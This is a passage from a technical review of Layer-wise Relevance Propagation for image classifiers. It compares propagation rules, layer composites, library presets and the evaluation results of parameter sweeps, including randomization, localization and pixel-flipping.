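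The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still shares its lower layers with the original. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no classifier built on them can either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that lakes and grass stayed irrelevant, while faces and the outlines of objects stayed visible. They also prove that strongly activated features tend to dominate the output under random weights. If two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron that receives positive input from the stronger group.

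Skip connections preserve even more of the original network. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The part of the heatmap that came through the skip connection hardly changed. This is correct, because randomizing the layer did not affect that part of the computation.

These arguments explain why a good heatmap may keep some similarity after randomization, but not why the positive-only rule should give almost identical heatmaps for different classes of an intact network, as Sixt and colleagues found. The two groups also used different settings. In the VGG-16 experiment, Binder and colleagues lowered gamma from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and used LRP-0 in the fully connected ones, so their heatmaps do not show that the positive-only rule is sensitive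 to the class. They accept that randomizing the weights should change the heatmap, but they recommend using the test only to check whether there is any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Other experiments also give reasons against ranking. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, an LRP variant that splits the network into two parts. The rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomization was about 1.00, but the SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56, so the result depends on the similarity measure. It also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which is known for failing the original test, both passed.

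There is less agreement on what an unchanged heatmap means. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that modified backpropagation displays the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats alpha-beta LRP as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels. The paths of a trained and a randomized network differed clearly even where their heatmaps looked alike. This suggests that some information about the upper layers survives the backward pass and is lost only when the paths are added up for each pixel to make the heatmap.

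### Stability and target sensitivity

Too little gamma lets noise grow, and too much makes the classes indistinguishable. Maess and colleagues measure both effects using the matrix for the whole network. They scale each class heatmap to sum to one, use the heatmaps as the matrix's columns, and compute its singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies vectors in different perpendicular directions.

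They define stability as 1/σ_1, because a small σ_1 limits how large a heatmap can become. Target sensitivity is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. If only σ_1 differs from zero, the matrix has rank one and all class heatmaps have the same pattern. Multiplying the two measures gives the stability-sensitivity metric (SSM):

SSM = √(σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1

The SSM is 1 for a rank-one matrix and reaches its maximum when all singular values are equal. That maximum is about 3.2 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand.

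The experiments used 100 test images each from ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For ImageNet, Maess and colleagues used VGG-16 and applied the gamma rule only in the first three of its five convolutional blocks, with a special rule for pixels in the first layer. For MNIST, they trained a network with six convolutional layers, more than the task requires, so that it would be hard to explain. They applied the gamma rule in every layer of this network except the last.

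In both networks, a larger gamma increased stability and reduced target sensitivity. At γ = 0.005 the ImageNet heatmaps were noisy but differed between classes, and at γ = 0.3 they were clean but less specific. The SSM was highest at γ = 0.04 for both datasets. The gamma rule acted on six convolutional layers in each network, which makes this agreement less surprising. The agreement does not show that 0.04 would also suit a network in which the rule acts on 30 layers.

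Maess and colleagues compared the SSM with pixel-flipping, stopping after removing 5% of the features, and with Shannon entropy, which is low when the relevance sits on few pixels. All three measures favoured intermediate values of gamma, but not the same ones:

| Measure | Best gamma, ImageNet | Best gamma, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.3 | 0.1 |

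The disagreement on ImageNet is substantial, since pixel-flipping gave its best result at exactly the parameter value that Maess and colleagues use to illustrate low target sensitivity. This may be because pixel-flipping tracks the score of a single class. If a photograph contains one main object, a heatmap that marks the object can score well even if it would look the same for every other class.

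The SSM is computed from the heatmaps alone, without comparing them with the network's behaviour, a weakness similar to the one Binder and colleagues found in the randomization test. If every class had a heatmap of independent noise with the same overall strength, the singular values would be nearly equal and the SSM would be close to its maximum. A high SSM is therefore informative only alongside a test such as pixel-flipping.

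Even the best SSM values were low. The median at γ = 0.04 was 1.24 for ImageNet and 1.18 for MNIST, which means the largest singular value accounts for about 65% and 72% of the sum of squared singular values, respectively. Heatmaps for different classes therefore had much in common even at the best γ. Some overlap is expected because all classes share the same image and lower layers. For one photograph, raising γ from 0.04 to 0.11 shifted the heatmap towards even fewer singular values.

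SmoothGrad, a method unrelated to LRP's propagation rules, shows a similar trade-off. It adds random noise to several copies of an image, computes the gradient for each and averages the results. Maess and colleagues used ten copies and varied the standard deviation of the noise. More noise made the averaged heatmap more stable and less sensitive to the class, just as a larger gamma does. On ImageNet, the SSM was highest at a noise level of 0.32, while pixel-flipping was best at 0.1. The best amount of smoothing was therefore lower for pixel-flipping than for the SSM, the reverse of the result for gamma. On MNIST, the noise level had no visible effect on the SSM.

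With each method at its best parameter value, SmoothGrad had a slightly higher SSM than LRP on ImageNet (1.31 against 1.24) and the same pixel-flipping score. On MNIST, LRP was better on both measures. These comparisons do not establish that either method is better in general, but they show that the tension between noise and class information is not unique to LRP.

### Averaging LRP heatmaps

LRP heatmaps can also be averaged, for example over versions of a tissue image with varied colours. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) examines how many versions such an average needs. For any method with bounded scores, the random error of an average over m versions falls in proportion to 1/√m. The number of versions needed to guarantee a given precision grows with the square of the range of possible scores, so limits on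 the scores matter here too.

For the alpha-beta rule in a network with n layers and a starting relevance of 1, they derive a range of

2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1) if β > 0, and 1 if β = 0

With β = 1 and five layers, the published limit is 768. It is not the tightest possible, because the factor of 3 per layer from the earlier table gives a range of only 243 when relevance is conserved. Both values grow exponentially with depth, whereas the range for the positive-only rule stays at 1. Neither depends on the size of the network's weights, but the corresponding limit for the gradient contains the product of the weight norms of all layers, which can be very large.

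Their result for the gamma rule requires γ > 1 and, in the notation used here, c < √γ at every neuron with positive contributions. An active ReLU neuron without bias always meets the second condition because its c is below 1. The condition can fail for neurons with biases or other activation functions, and the experiments did not test whether it held.

Those experiments used ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, averaged the heatmaps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. For ResNet-50 with 100 noisy copies per set, the median distance for the squared gradient was 655 times as large as for β = 0 and 102 times as large as for β = 1.

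Most of this advantage comes from scale, because gradients and LRP scores have very different magnitudes. When the averages were scaled to equal length, the ratios were 3.1 and 1.3. With only 25 copies, β = 1 had no advantage over the gradient. In Swin-V2-Tiny, the gamma rule did worse than the gradient, with scaled distances more than twice as large. The gamma values were 100 and 1,000, which are close to the positive-only limit, so these results can't be used to judge values such as 0.04 or 0.25.

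Binder and colleagues suggest that LRP heatmaps change so little in randomization tests because they are independent of weight size. This does not follow directly, since two heatmaps can stay within the same limit on their scores and still highlight entirely different pixels. Rank collapse explains the result more directly because it concerns the pattern of the scores and not only their size. Fast convergence does not prove quality either, since a method that produced the same heatmap for every image would need only one copy to converge.

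## Why different layers get different rules

Early LRP studies applied one rule to the whole network and switched to another when the network changed. The setting α = 2, β = 1 worked less well for GoogleNet than for CaffeNet, and Montavon and colleagues report that α = 1, β = 0 was more stable for GoogleNet. Any uniform rule is a compromise, because LRP-0 becomes noisy in deep networks and the positive-only rule fails to distinguish between classes. A composite uses a rule that distinguishes between classes in the layers near the output, and one that suppresses noise in the lower layers.

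Kohlbrenner and colleagues noticed a pattern in how papers from 2017 to 2019 assigned rules to layers, and named it LRP-CMP. It uses LRP-0, or the epsilon rule with a very small ε, in the fully connected layers, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and a special rule at the input. The earlier papers had justified it only by how the heatmaps looked. Samek and colleagues give an example of this kind of evidence in their review, using a network that estimates age from photographs. The heatmaps were easier to interpret after they switched to a composite of rules. In one photograph, the heatmaps showed baldness as evidence for the age groups 0–2 and 60+, and against 25–32.

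LRP-CMP can refer to different settings. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) uses the name for a mix of LRP-0, the epsilon rule and the gamma rule. The uniform positive-only rule also remained in use. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes it as an alternative default for images, with the advantage of having no free parameter.

### Fully connected layers

VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, which use the features found by the convolutional layers as evidence for or against each class. Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons that detect fur, floppy ears and stripes, with activations of 2, 1 and 1. The weights for "dog" are 1, 2 and −1, and those for "cat" are 1, −1 and 2, so both classes score 3.

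LRP-0 gives the three neurons relevances of 2, 2 and −1 for "dog", and 2, −1 and 2 for "cat". Their cosine similarity is 0. The positive-only rule gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0 for "dog", and 1.5, 0 and 1.5 for "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Without the negative scores, the shared fur feature makes the two explanations more alike, and rank collapse in the layers below increases the similarity further.

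Pahde and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks. Two of their settings use α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers. The uniform setting also uses it in the fully connected layers, while the composite uses the epsilon rule there. In the random-logit test with VGG-16, the uniform setting scored 1.00 on all three datasets, which means its heatmaps for different classes were practically the same. The composite scored between 0.47 and 0.57. Because the settings differed only in the fully connected layers, this is good evidence that the choice of rule there matters.

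Kohlbrenner and colleagues add that the alpha-beta rule assumes positive activations, but class scores can be negative. When the score is negative, as in the earlier example of −2, the positive-only rule assigns all the relevance to the inputs that raised the score.

### Convolutional layers

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers below its fully connected layers. Using LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a very small ε in these convolutional layers would leave the heatmap noisy because of shattered gradients, which the gamma and alpha-beta rules counteract. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also consider it natural to treat positive and negative contributions separately in these layers, because each filter responds to a local feature and passes its result to a ReLU. However, the gamma and alpha-beta rules make the fine detail in the heatmap depend less on the class.

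Pooling layers also require a choice. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* recommends keeping the ordinary gradient for max-pooling, so that the largest activation receives all the relevance. An LRP tutorial from TU Berlin instead suggests treating max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, which spreads the relevance over several positions.

### The first layer: box and flat rules

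A hidden activation of zero means that a feature is absent, but a pixel value of zero means black in a raw image, or average brightness if normalization has subtracted the mean. LRP-0 and the gamma and alpha-beta rules all multiply the pixel value by the weight, so they assign no relevance to a pixel with value zero.

A neuron can detect an edge by subtracting one pixel from another, with weights of 1 and −1. If the first pixel is bright (0.9) and the second is black (0), the neuron's activation is 0.9. LRP-0 assigns all the relevance to the bright pixel, although the edge depends equally on the black one.

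Normalizing the image by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25 changes the pixel values to 1.6 and −2, and the weights have to become 0.25 and −0.25 for the neuron to produce the same output. The contributions are now 0.4 and 0.5, so LRP-0 gives 44% of the relevance to the bright pixel and 56% to the black one. The heatmap has changed even though the picture and the neuron's activation are the same.

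The box rule, also written z^B, avoids this by measuring each pixel from the end of its permitted range. Let l_j and h_j be the lowest and highest possible values of pixel j. Then

R_j = Σ_k (x_j w_jk − l_j w_jk⁺ − h_j w_jk⁻) / Σ_i (x_i w_ik − l_i w_ik⁺ − h_i w_ik⁻) · R_k

where w_jk⁺ has the same meaning as in the gamma rule, and w_jk⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. For a positive weight, the numerator is w_jk (x_j − l_j), the amount by which the pixel raises the neuron's input above the lowest value possible for that pixel. For a negative weight it is w_jk (x_j − h_j), which measures the same thing from the other end. No share can be negative as long as the pixels stay within their range.

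The two numerators are 0.9 and 1 in both the raw image, where pixels range from 0 to 1, and the normalized image, where they range from −2 to 2. The box rule therefore gives the same heatmap for both versions, provided that the bounds change along with the pixels.

| Rule | Bright pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, raw image | 100% | 0% |
| LRP-0, normalized image | 44% | 56% |
| Box, either image | 47% | 53% |
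| Flat, either image | 50% | 50% |

The box rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition. For this rule, the root point lies on the line from the actual image to the combination of permitted pixel values that minimizes the neuron's input. The search direction v_j is x_j − l_j for positive weights and x_j − h_j for negative weights.

Wrong bounds undo these advantages. If they are too narrow, some numerators become negative and the denominator can approach zero. If they are much too wide, the shares depend almost entirely on the size of the weights. In a GitHub discussion, one contributor reports unstable results when the bounds are far below the actual range of the data. Small errors do less harm. In the example, using −3 and 3 instead of −2 and 2 changes the shares only from 47% and 53% to 48% and 52%.

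The flat rule ignores both the pixel values and the weights. It divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs:

R_j = Σ_k (1 / n_k) · R_k

where n_k is the number of inputs to neuron k and the sum runs over the neurons that j feeds. Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the documentation of an LRP package for the Julia language, describes it as similar to the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, but with every weight set to one and the biases set to zero.

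A neuron in the first layer of VGG-16 has 27 inputs, covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels. The flat rule gives each input 1/27 of the neuron's relevance, so the three colour values of a pixel always have equal relevance. The rule cannot show whether the neuron responded to the bright or the dark side of an edge, but its result does not depend on how the image was normalized.

### How the flat rule coarsens the heatmap

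A single flat layer blurs the heatmap slightly, and each additional one blurs it more. For example, if each neuron in a row has three neighbouring inputs and one neuron has a relevance of 1, one flat layer spreads that relevance over three positions, with 1/3 each. After two layers it covers five positions, with shares of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and after three it covers seven.

Pooling layers make the spread much wider. If the first three convolutional layers of VGG-16 use the flat rule, the relevance of one neuron can reach 10 × 10 pixels. If all 13 use it, the relevance can reach 196 × 196 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, with most of it near the centre of that area. The heatmap then mainly shows how the fully connected layers divided relevance among the positions of a 7 × 7 grid.

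Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate this with heatmaps for a dog and a cat in the same photograph. The heatmaps show local features such as edges when the flat rule is used only at the input, but show only roughly where each animal is when it is used throughout the convolutional layers. These coarser heatmaps resemble those from class activation mapping, which enlarges the network's last feature map to the size of the image.

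Some researchers want this loss of detail. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, earlier studies used additional flat layers to compare networks of different depths or make heatmaps easier to read. Blurring makes two networks' heatmaps look more alike partly because it removes details that might differ between them. The geoscience paper *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) also includes composites with and without flat rules in the lowest layers.

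### Presets in common software

Most users choose a composite by name from a software library. The presets in Zennit assign rules as follows:

| Preset | First layer | Other convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 1, β = 0 | Epsilon |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | Flat | α = 1, β = 0 | Epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 | Epsilon |
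| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | Flat | α = 2, β = 1 | Epsilon |
| EpsilonGammaBox | Box | Gamma, γ = 0.25 | Epsilon |
| ExcitationBackprop | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 1, β = 0 |

According to Zennit's *Attribution of Neural Networks using PyTorch*, the composites EpsilonPlus, EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 correspond to PresetA, PresetAFlat and PresetB in the older library iNNvestigate.

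The default epsilon in these presets is 0.000001. A neuron with an input sum of 0.1 then passes on 99.999% of its relevance, so the epsilon rule in these presets is in practice LRP-0. Someone who wants epsilon to absorb noise has to raise it. *LRP*, a documentation page for PnPXAI, another library built on Zennit, lists the same default for its composites but 0.25 for its uniform epsilon setting. Two users who report "LRP-epsilon with default parameters" could therefore have used values that differ by a factor of 250,000.

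The libraries use the same γ, 0.25, but handle the box bounds differently. Zennit requires the user to supply them, whereas PnPXAI sets them to −3 and 3 by default. With the usual ImageNet normalization, pixel values range from about −2.1 to 2.6, with slightly different limits for each colour.

Biases and batch normalization are easier to overlook. Zennit includes the bias in the denominator unless the user sets the bias to zero. In Julia-XAI, the gamma rule also multiplies positive biases by 1 + γ, which increases the share of relevance they take. Zennit's presets do not merge batch normalization into the adjacent layers by default. Merging them, called canonization, leaves the network's output unchanged but can alter the heatmap, because LRP can treat two consecutive linear layers differently from a single layer that computes the same function.

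The presets assign rules by layer type, so the same preset treats different networks differently. EpsilonGammaBox applies the epsilon rule to three of the 16 weight layers in VGG-16, but only to the last layer of ResNet-50. The results of Pahde and colleagues only partly support the expectation that networks with a single fully connected layer have less class-specific heatmaps. With the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutions, the random-logit score on ImageNet was at most 0.57 for VGG-16, 0.70 for ResNet-18 and 0.48 for DenseNet-121. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 both have one fully connected layer, but one has a higher maximum score than VGG-16 and the other a lower one, so other features of the architecture must matter too.

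### Testing composites against uniform rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether composites improve on uniform rules. They used CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, many of which show objects of several classes, and computed a heatmap for every class present in each photograph, about 15,000 in total. They also used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each with one labelled class. They always explained the correct class, whether or not the network had predicted it.

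Their main measure is the localization score weighted for object size, described earlier. The table also gives the unweighted share of positive relevance inside the bounding box. Composites use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the listed α in the convolutions, with β = α − 1. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes back only positive values at each ReLU.

| Setting | VOC, weighted | VOC, plain | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, plain |
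|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat first layer | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| LRP-0 | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Uniform, α = 2 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
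| Uniform, α = 1 | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

All four composites scored higher than the other methods on the weighted measure for both datasets. The lead was large on VOC, where the best composite scored 2.716, compared with 2.128 for LRP-0 and 1.486 for uniform α = 1. On ImageNet, the best composite scored 1.902, but the weakest composite beat uniform α = 2 by only 0.002. On the plain measure, uniform α = 2 and guided backpropagation both beat three of the four composites on ImageNet.

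The two measures differ because the weighted one gives small objects more influence. A heatmap entirely inside a box covering half the image scores 2, and one entirely inside a box covering a tenth scores 10. For ImageNet objects covering at most a quarter of the image, the best composite placed 39.7% of its positive relevance in the box, compared with 33.2% for uniform α = 2. Composites therefore show their clearest advantage on small objects.

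Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning its parameters. This is true on VOC, where replacing the alpha-beta rule with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers raised the weighted score by 1.18 for α = 1 and by 0.63 for α = 2, while switching alpha within the composite changed it by only 0.19. On ImageNet, however, the two choices mattered about equally: the same replacement added about 0.095 for either alpha, and changing alpha from 1 to 2 within the composite added 0.093. Without a flat first layer, the better alpha was 1 on VOC and 2 on ImageNet. The flat rule helped only when α = 2.

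The table also shows that LRP-0 and uniform α = 1 swap ranks between the two datasets. The researchers attribute LRP-0's drop with VGG-16 to shattered gradients. They also point out that the alpha-beta rule marks every object in a photograph, which hurts its results more on VOC, where several classes often appear together.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because the network, dataset and software all changed together. Even the drop in LRP-0's score is hard to interpret, because ImageNet objects fill more of the image (an average of 55%, versus 32% on VOC), which lowers the highest score a heatmap can reach.

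Pahde and colleagues later compared the composite of the epsilon rule and α = 1, β = 0 with the uniform positive-only rule on several datasets, using the same architecture, VGG-16. Without canonization, the composite placed more relevance on the object on VOC (0.36 against 0.33) and COCO (0.29 against 0.26), another dataset of varied scenes, but less on ImageNet (0.64 against 0.68). With canonization, the composite also led on ImageNet (0.71 against 0.70), but its lead was still larger on VOC and COCO. These results support the view that the positive-only rule does worse when an image contains several classes. They do not help explain the drop for LRP-0, because the comparison did not include it.

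### Should relevance lie on the object?

Localization assumes that the network relies on the object, so it can give a higher score to the wrong heatmap. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a heatmap that correctly marks the water scores lower than one that wrongly marks the boat.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering its surroundings. They filled the covered area with the average pixel values of the training set. The difference was especially clear for small objects, where covering the object removes far fewer pixels than covering the background, so the larger drop is unlikely to be due simply to the amount of image removed.

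The check supports the assumption on average, but a network can rely on the object in most images and on the background in others. The check also doesn't show that all the relevance should lie on the object. If the background supplies a fifth of the evidence, an accurate heatmap should put about a fifth of its relevance there, yet the localization score keeps rising as that share falls to zero. Covering also creates images unlike the training images, and a grey rectangle over the object still reveals its position and approximate size.

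Localization is therefore better for detecting large failures, such as a heatmap for "dog" that marks the cat, than for ranking settings with similar scores. The gap between 2.716 and 1.486 on VOC is large enough to suggest a real difference in how well the settings separate classes, but a gap as small as 1.704 against 1.702 is no reason to prefer one setting. Even a large gap doesn't show whether a heatmap marks the right parts of the object, because every pixel inside the box counts equally.

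## What parameter sweeps on image classifiers found

A parameter sweep varies only values such as epsilon or gamma and keeps the network and images fixed, whereas the comparisons of composites changed whole rules at once.

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* reports an early sweep of three values of epsilon (0.01, 1 and 100) and two of beta (0 and 1), each as a uniform rule. The researchers ranked the settings by pixel-flipping on 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scenes. The best setting was ε = 1, followed by ε = 0.01, ε = 100, β = 1 and β = 0, the positive-only rule. The order was the same for both datasets, but it depended on how LRP handled the network's renormalization layers, which scale each activation according to its neighbours. When the researchers treated these layers as if they did nothing, ε =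 100 ranked above ε = 0.01.

### A separate gamma for each part of the network

Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of a VGG-13 with batch normalization into four groups: convolutional layers 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and the fully connected layers. Each group had its own gamma, set to 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. They ran all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 settings. They scored the heatmaps for faithfulness, localization, sparseness, robustness and target sensitivity. They measured faithfulness with a version of pixel-flipping that blurs whole regions.

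Robustness depended mainly on gamma in the three lowest layers, and gamma in the other layer groups had no visible effect. This may be because the lowest layers determine the finest detail in a heatmap, which image noise also disturbs most, but the experiment does not test this.

The random-logit score depended mostly on gamma in the fully connected layers. This fits the earlier example, where the explanations for the dog and the cat became more alike without negative scores, which a large gamma suppresses. Maess and colleagues found that raising gamma in the convolutional layers also reduced target sensitivity.

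Pahde and colleagues show heatmaps of three photographs for the best and worst settings according to faithfulness, localization and sparseness. The best setting was different for each measure, and the resulting heatmaps looked different. However, a large gamma in the lowest layers helped on all three measures because it made the heatmaps less noisy. The caption assigns the best values to convolutional layers 1–4, 5–10 and 10–13, although a VGG-13 has only ten convolutional layers.

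The curves behind these findings are averages. For example, the score for γ = 0.1 in the lowest layers is the mean over all 216 combinations of the other three gammas. The curves therefore show which group of layers matters most on average, but not whether the best gamma for one group depends on the gammas in the others. In five sixths of those 216 combinations, gamma is positive in the fully connected layers, where the usual composites apply LRP-0 or the epsilon rule.

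Canonization strongly affected which gamma in the lowest layers gave the most faithful heatmaps. This may be because batch normalization can multiply a convolution's output by a negative factor. Merging the two layers then turns positive convolution weights into negative ones, so the gamma rule enlarges different contributions before and after merging. A recommended gamma is hard to reuse unless the paper also states how the researchers handled batch normalization.

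### Grid localization and the step between 0.01 and 0.1

Pahde and colleagues did not search gamma values between 0 and 0.1. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested gammas of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, as well as the positive-only limit. They used VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the box rule in the first convolutional layer and the gamma rule in the other convolutional layers.

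Each test image was a 2 × 2 grid of four ImageNet photographs of different classes, and the heatmap explained the score of one class. The localization score is the share of positive relevance that lies in the photograph of that class. A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one with equal relevance everywhere scores 0.25. The grids included only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, to make it unlikely that one photograph contained evidence for the class of another.

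Localization was poor for gammas up to 0.01, particularly when LRP propagated relevance down to the pixels. For gammas of 0.1 and 0.25 and for the positive-only limit, localization was high in both networks, whether relevance was measured at the pixels, a middle layer or the last convolutional layer. The main change therefore happened between 0.01 and 0.1, but the experiment included no values between those two.

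Rao and colleagues explain the result by the sign of the relevance. Even the epsilon rule localizes well at the last convolutional layer. If the layers below pass on relevance only through positive contributions, the relevance keeps its sign, so the good localization is preserved down to the pixels.

Suppose the photograph of the explained class has a relevance of 4 at the last convolutional layer, and the other three have −1 each. The localization score is 1, because all the positive relevance is in the correct photograph. With the positive-only rule, the score remains 1 in the layers below. But if LRP-0 passes this relevance through neurons with a cancellation ratio of c = 0.9, each unit becomes 10 units of the same sign and 9 of the opposite sign. Unless some of these amounts cancel, the correct photograph now has 40 units of positive relevance and each of the others has 9, so the score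 falls to 0.60. With a finite gamma, the score is between 0.60 and 1.

By this explanation, the heatmap scores well while largely reproducing the relevance at the last convolutional layer and neglecting inhibition in the layers below. Rao and colleagues call for better ways to include these negative contributions.

Like the bounding-box scores, this test cannot show whether the heatmap marks the right details within a photograph. Sixt and colleagues found coarse control over whole regions in a VGG-16 composite, which is enough for a high score on a grid of four photographs.

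Positive relevance in the wrong photograph can be correct, because when a grid contained two breeds of dog, the features of one influenced the score of the other. Rao and colleagues built a second test in which each photograph has its own classification head and cannot influence the scores of the others. Gradient times input localized almost perfectly in this test but did poorly at the pixel level in the ordinary grid. Its noise in the ordinary grid therefore lies on pixels that are connected to the class score, even if their positive and negative effects largely cancel.

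If the effects cancel, averaging neighbouring pixels should reduce the noise without any change to the propagation rules. Blurring gradient-times-input heatmaps improved localization considerably in VGG-19, but brought no systematic improvement in ResNet-18 or in a VGG-19 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalization, which centres the inputs to the next layer around zero, makes the sign of a single contribution less meaningful. A larger gamma worked in ResNet-152 even though it also has batch normalization, which they had merged into the adjacent layers.

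### Pixel-flipping in two orders

*In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022), a master's thesis at TU Berlin, searched parameter settings for two composites on VGG-16. Both use the box rule in the first layer. The "Tutorial" composite uses the gamma rule in the rest of the first three convolutional blocks, the epsilon rule in the last two blocks and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. The "Decreasing-γ" composite sets gamma to 0.5 in the lower convolutional layers and to 0 at the top, with two adjustable values in between.

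Each composite had two parameters to search. Bermúdez Schettino tried 16 values for each parameter, zero and 15 logarithmically spaced values from 0.0001 to 1. He tested all 256 combinations per composite on the 50 validation images of one ImageNet class, the axolotl.

He divided each heatmap into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and removed the corresponding parts of the image, filling the gaps from their surroundings so that the altered images looked more natural. In one version, he removed the most relevant patches first, as is usual, so a smaller area under the curve of class scores is better. In the other, he removed the least relevant patches first, and a larger area is better because the score should stay high for as long as possible. As a control, he removed patches in random order, and the parameters made no difference, as expected.

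| Composite | Patches removed first | Best parameters | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Most relevant | γ ≈ 0.27, ε ≈ 1 | 243 |
| Decreasing-γ | Most relevant | γ ≈ 0.14 and 0.04 | 251 |
| Tutorial | Least relevant | γ ≈ 0.14, ε ≈ 1 | 629 |
| Decreasing-γ | Least relevant | γ ≈ 0.07 and 0.07 | 605 |

For Decreasing-γ, the first gamma applies to the lower of the two adjustable groups. The Tutorial composite scored better in both orders, but only by about 3% and 4%.

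The best setting for each composite depended on the patch order. In the Tutorial composite, the best gamma was about half as large when the least relevant patches came first. In Decreasing-γ, the lower gamma halved and the upper one roughly doubled. Bermúdez Schettino concludes that there is no global optimum because the best parameters depend on the measure.

Picking a single best setting exaggerates the disagreement between the two tests, because a broad range of settings performed about equally well. Each of the best gammas moved by only one step between the tests, a factor of about 1.9 in his logarithmic series. The four best heatmaps looked nearly the same, and they resembled the heatmap from the original Tutorial setting, with γ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25. In the test that started with the most relevant patches, the Tutorial composite did well with any gamma from about 0.1 to 1 combined with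 any epsilon from about 0.4 to 1.

The thesis text also says that the best gammas are closest to zero when the least relevant patches come first. It argues that this order focuses on negative relevance, which a small gamma preserves. But the best values it reports, 0.14 and 0.07, are well above zero.

The best epsilon in both orders was 1, the largest value searched, so a larger one might have done better. It is also unclear how to transfer this value to other software. The reference code for the Tutorial composite multiplies epsilon by the root mean square of the neurons' input sums before adding it to the denominator, so an epsilon of 1 is as large as a typical sum in the layer, whatever the scale of the activations. In a library that adds epsilon directly, the same value could be negligible or absorb almost all the relevance, depending on that scale.

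### How sensitive are other attribution methods?

LRP's sensitivity to its parameters can be compared with that of other attribution methods that have parameters. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied SmoothGrad and three other methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The sliding-patch method covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in the output. LIME hides random sets of small image regions and estimates how much each region matters. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small area whose blurring removes the evidence for the class.

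The researchers varied one parameter at a time and computed, for each photograph, the standard deviation of the resulting accuracy scores. For localization in ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 classifiers, this standard deviation averaged 51% of the mean score. LIME and Meaningful Perturbation gave different heatmaps even when only the random seed changed, which should not matter. LRP has no random component, so the same setting always gives the same heatmap.

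Some parameters mattered far more than others. In LIME, changing the number of image regions affected one accuracy measure about 130 times as much as changing the random seed. In Meaningful Perturbation, the number of optimization steps had 74 times the effect of the seed. Sweeps of LRP show a similar pattern. In preliminary tests for his thesis, Bermúdez Schettino found that changing gamma visibly altered the heatmaps, while changing epsilon hardly affected how they looked.

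Localization scores can vary even when the heatmaps barely change. When Bansal and colleagues changed the width of the sliding patch from 53 pixels to 52 or 54, the heatmaps stayed almost identical, but the localization scores had a standard deviation of about 10% of their mean. A small difference in localization scores between two LRP settings may therefore be weak evidence that their heatmaps differ.

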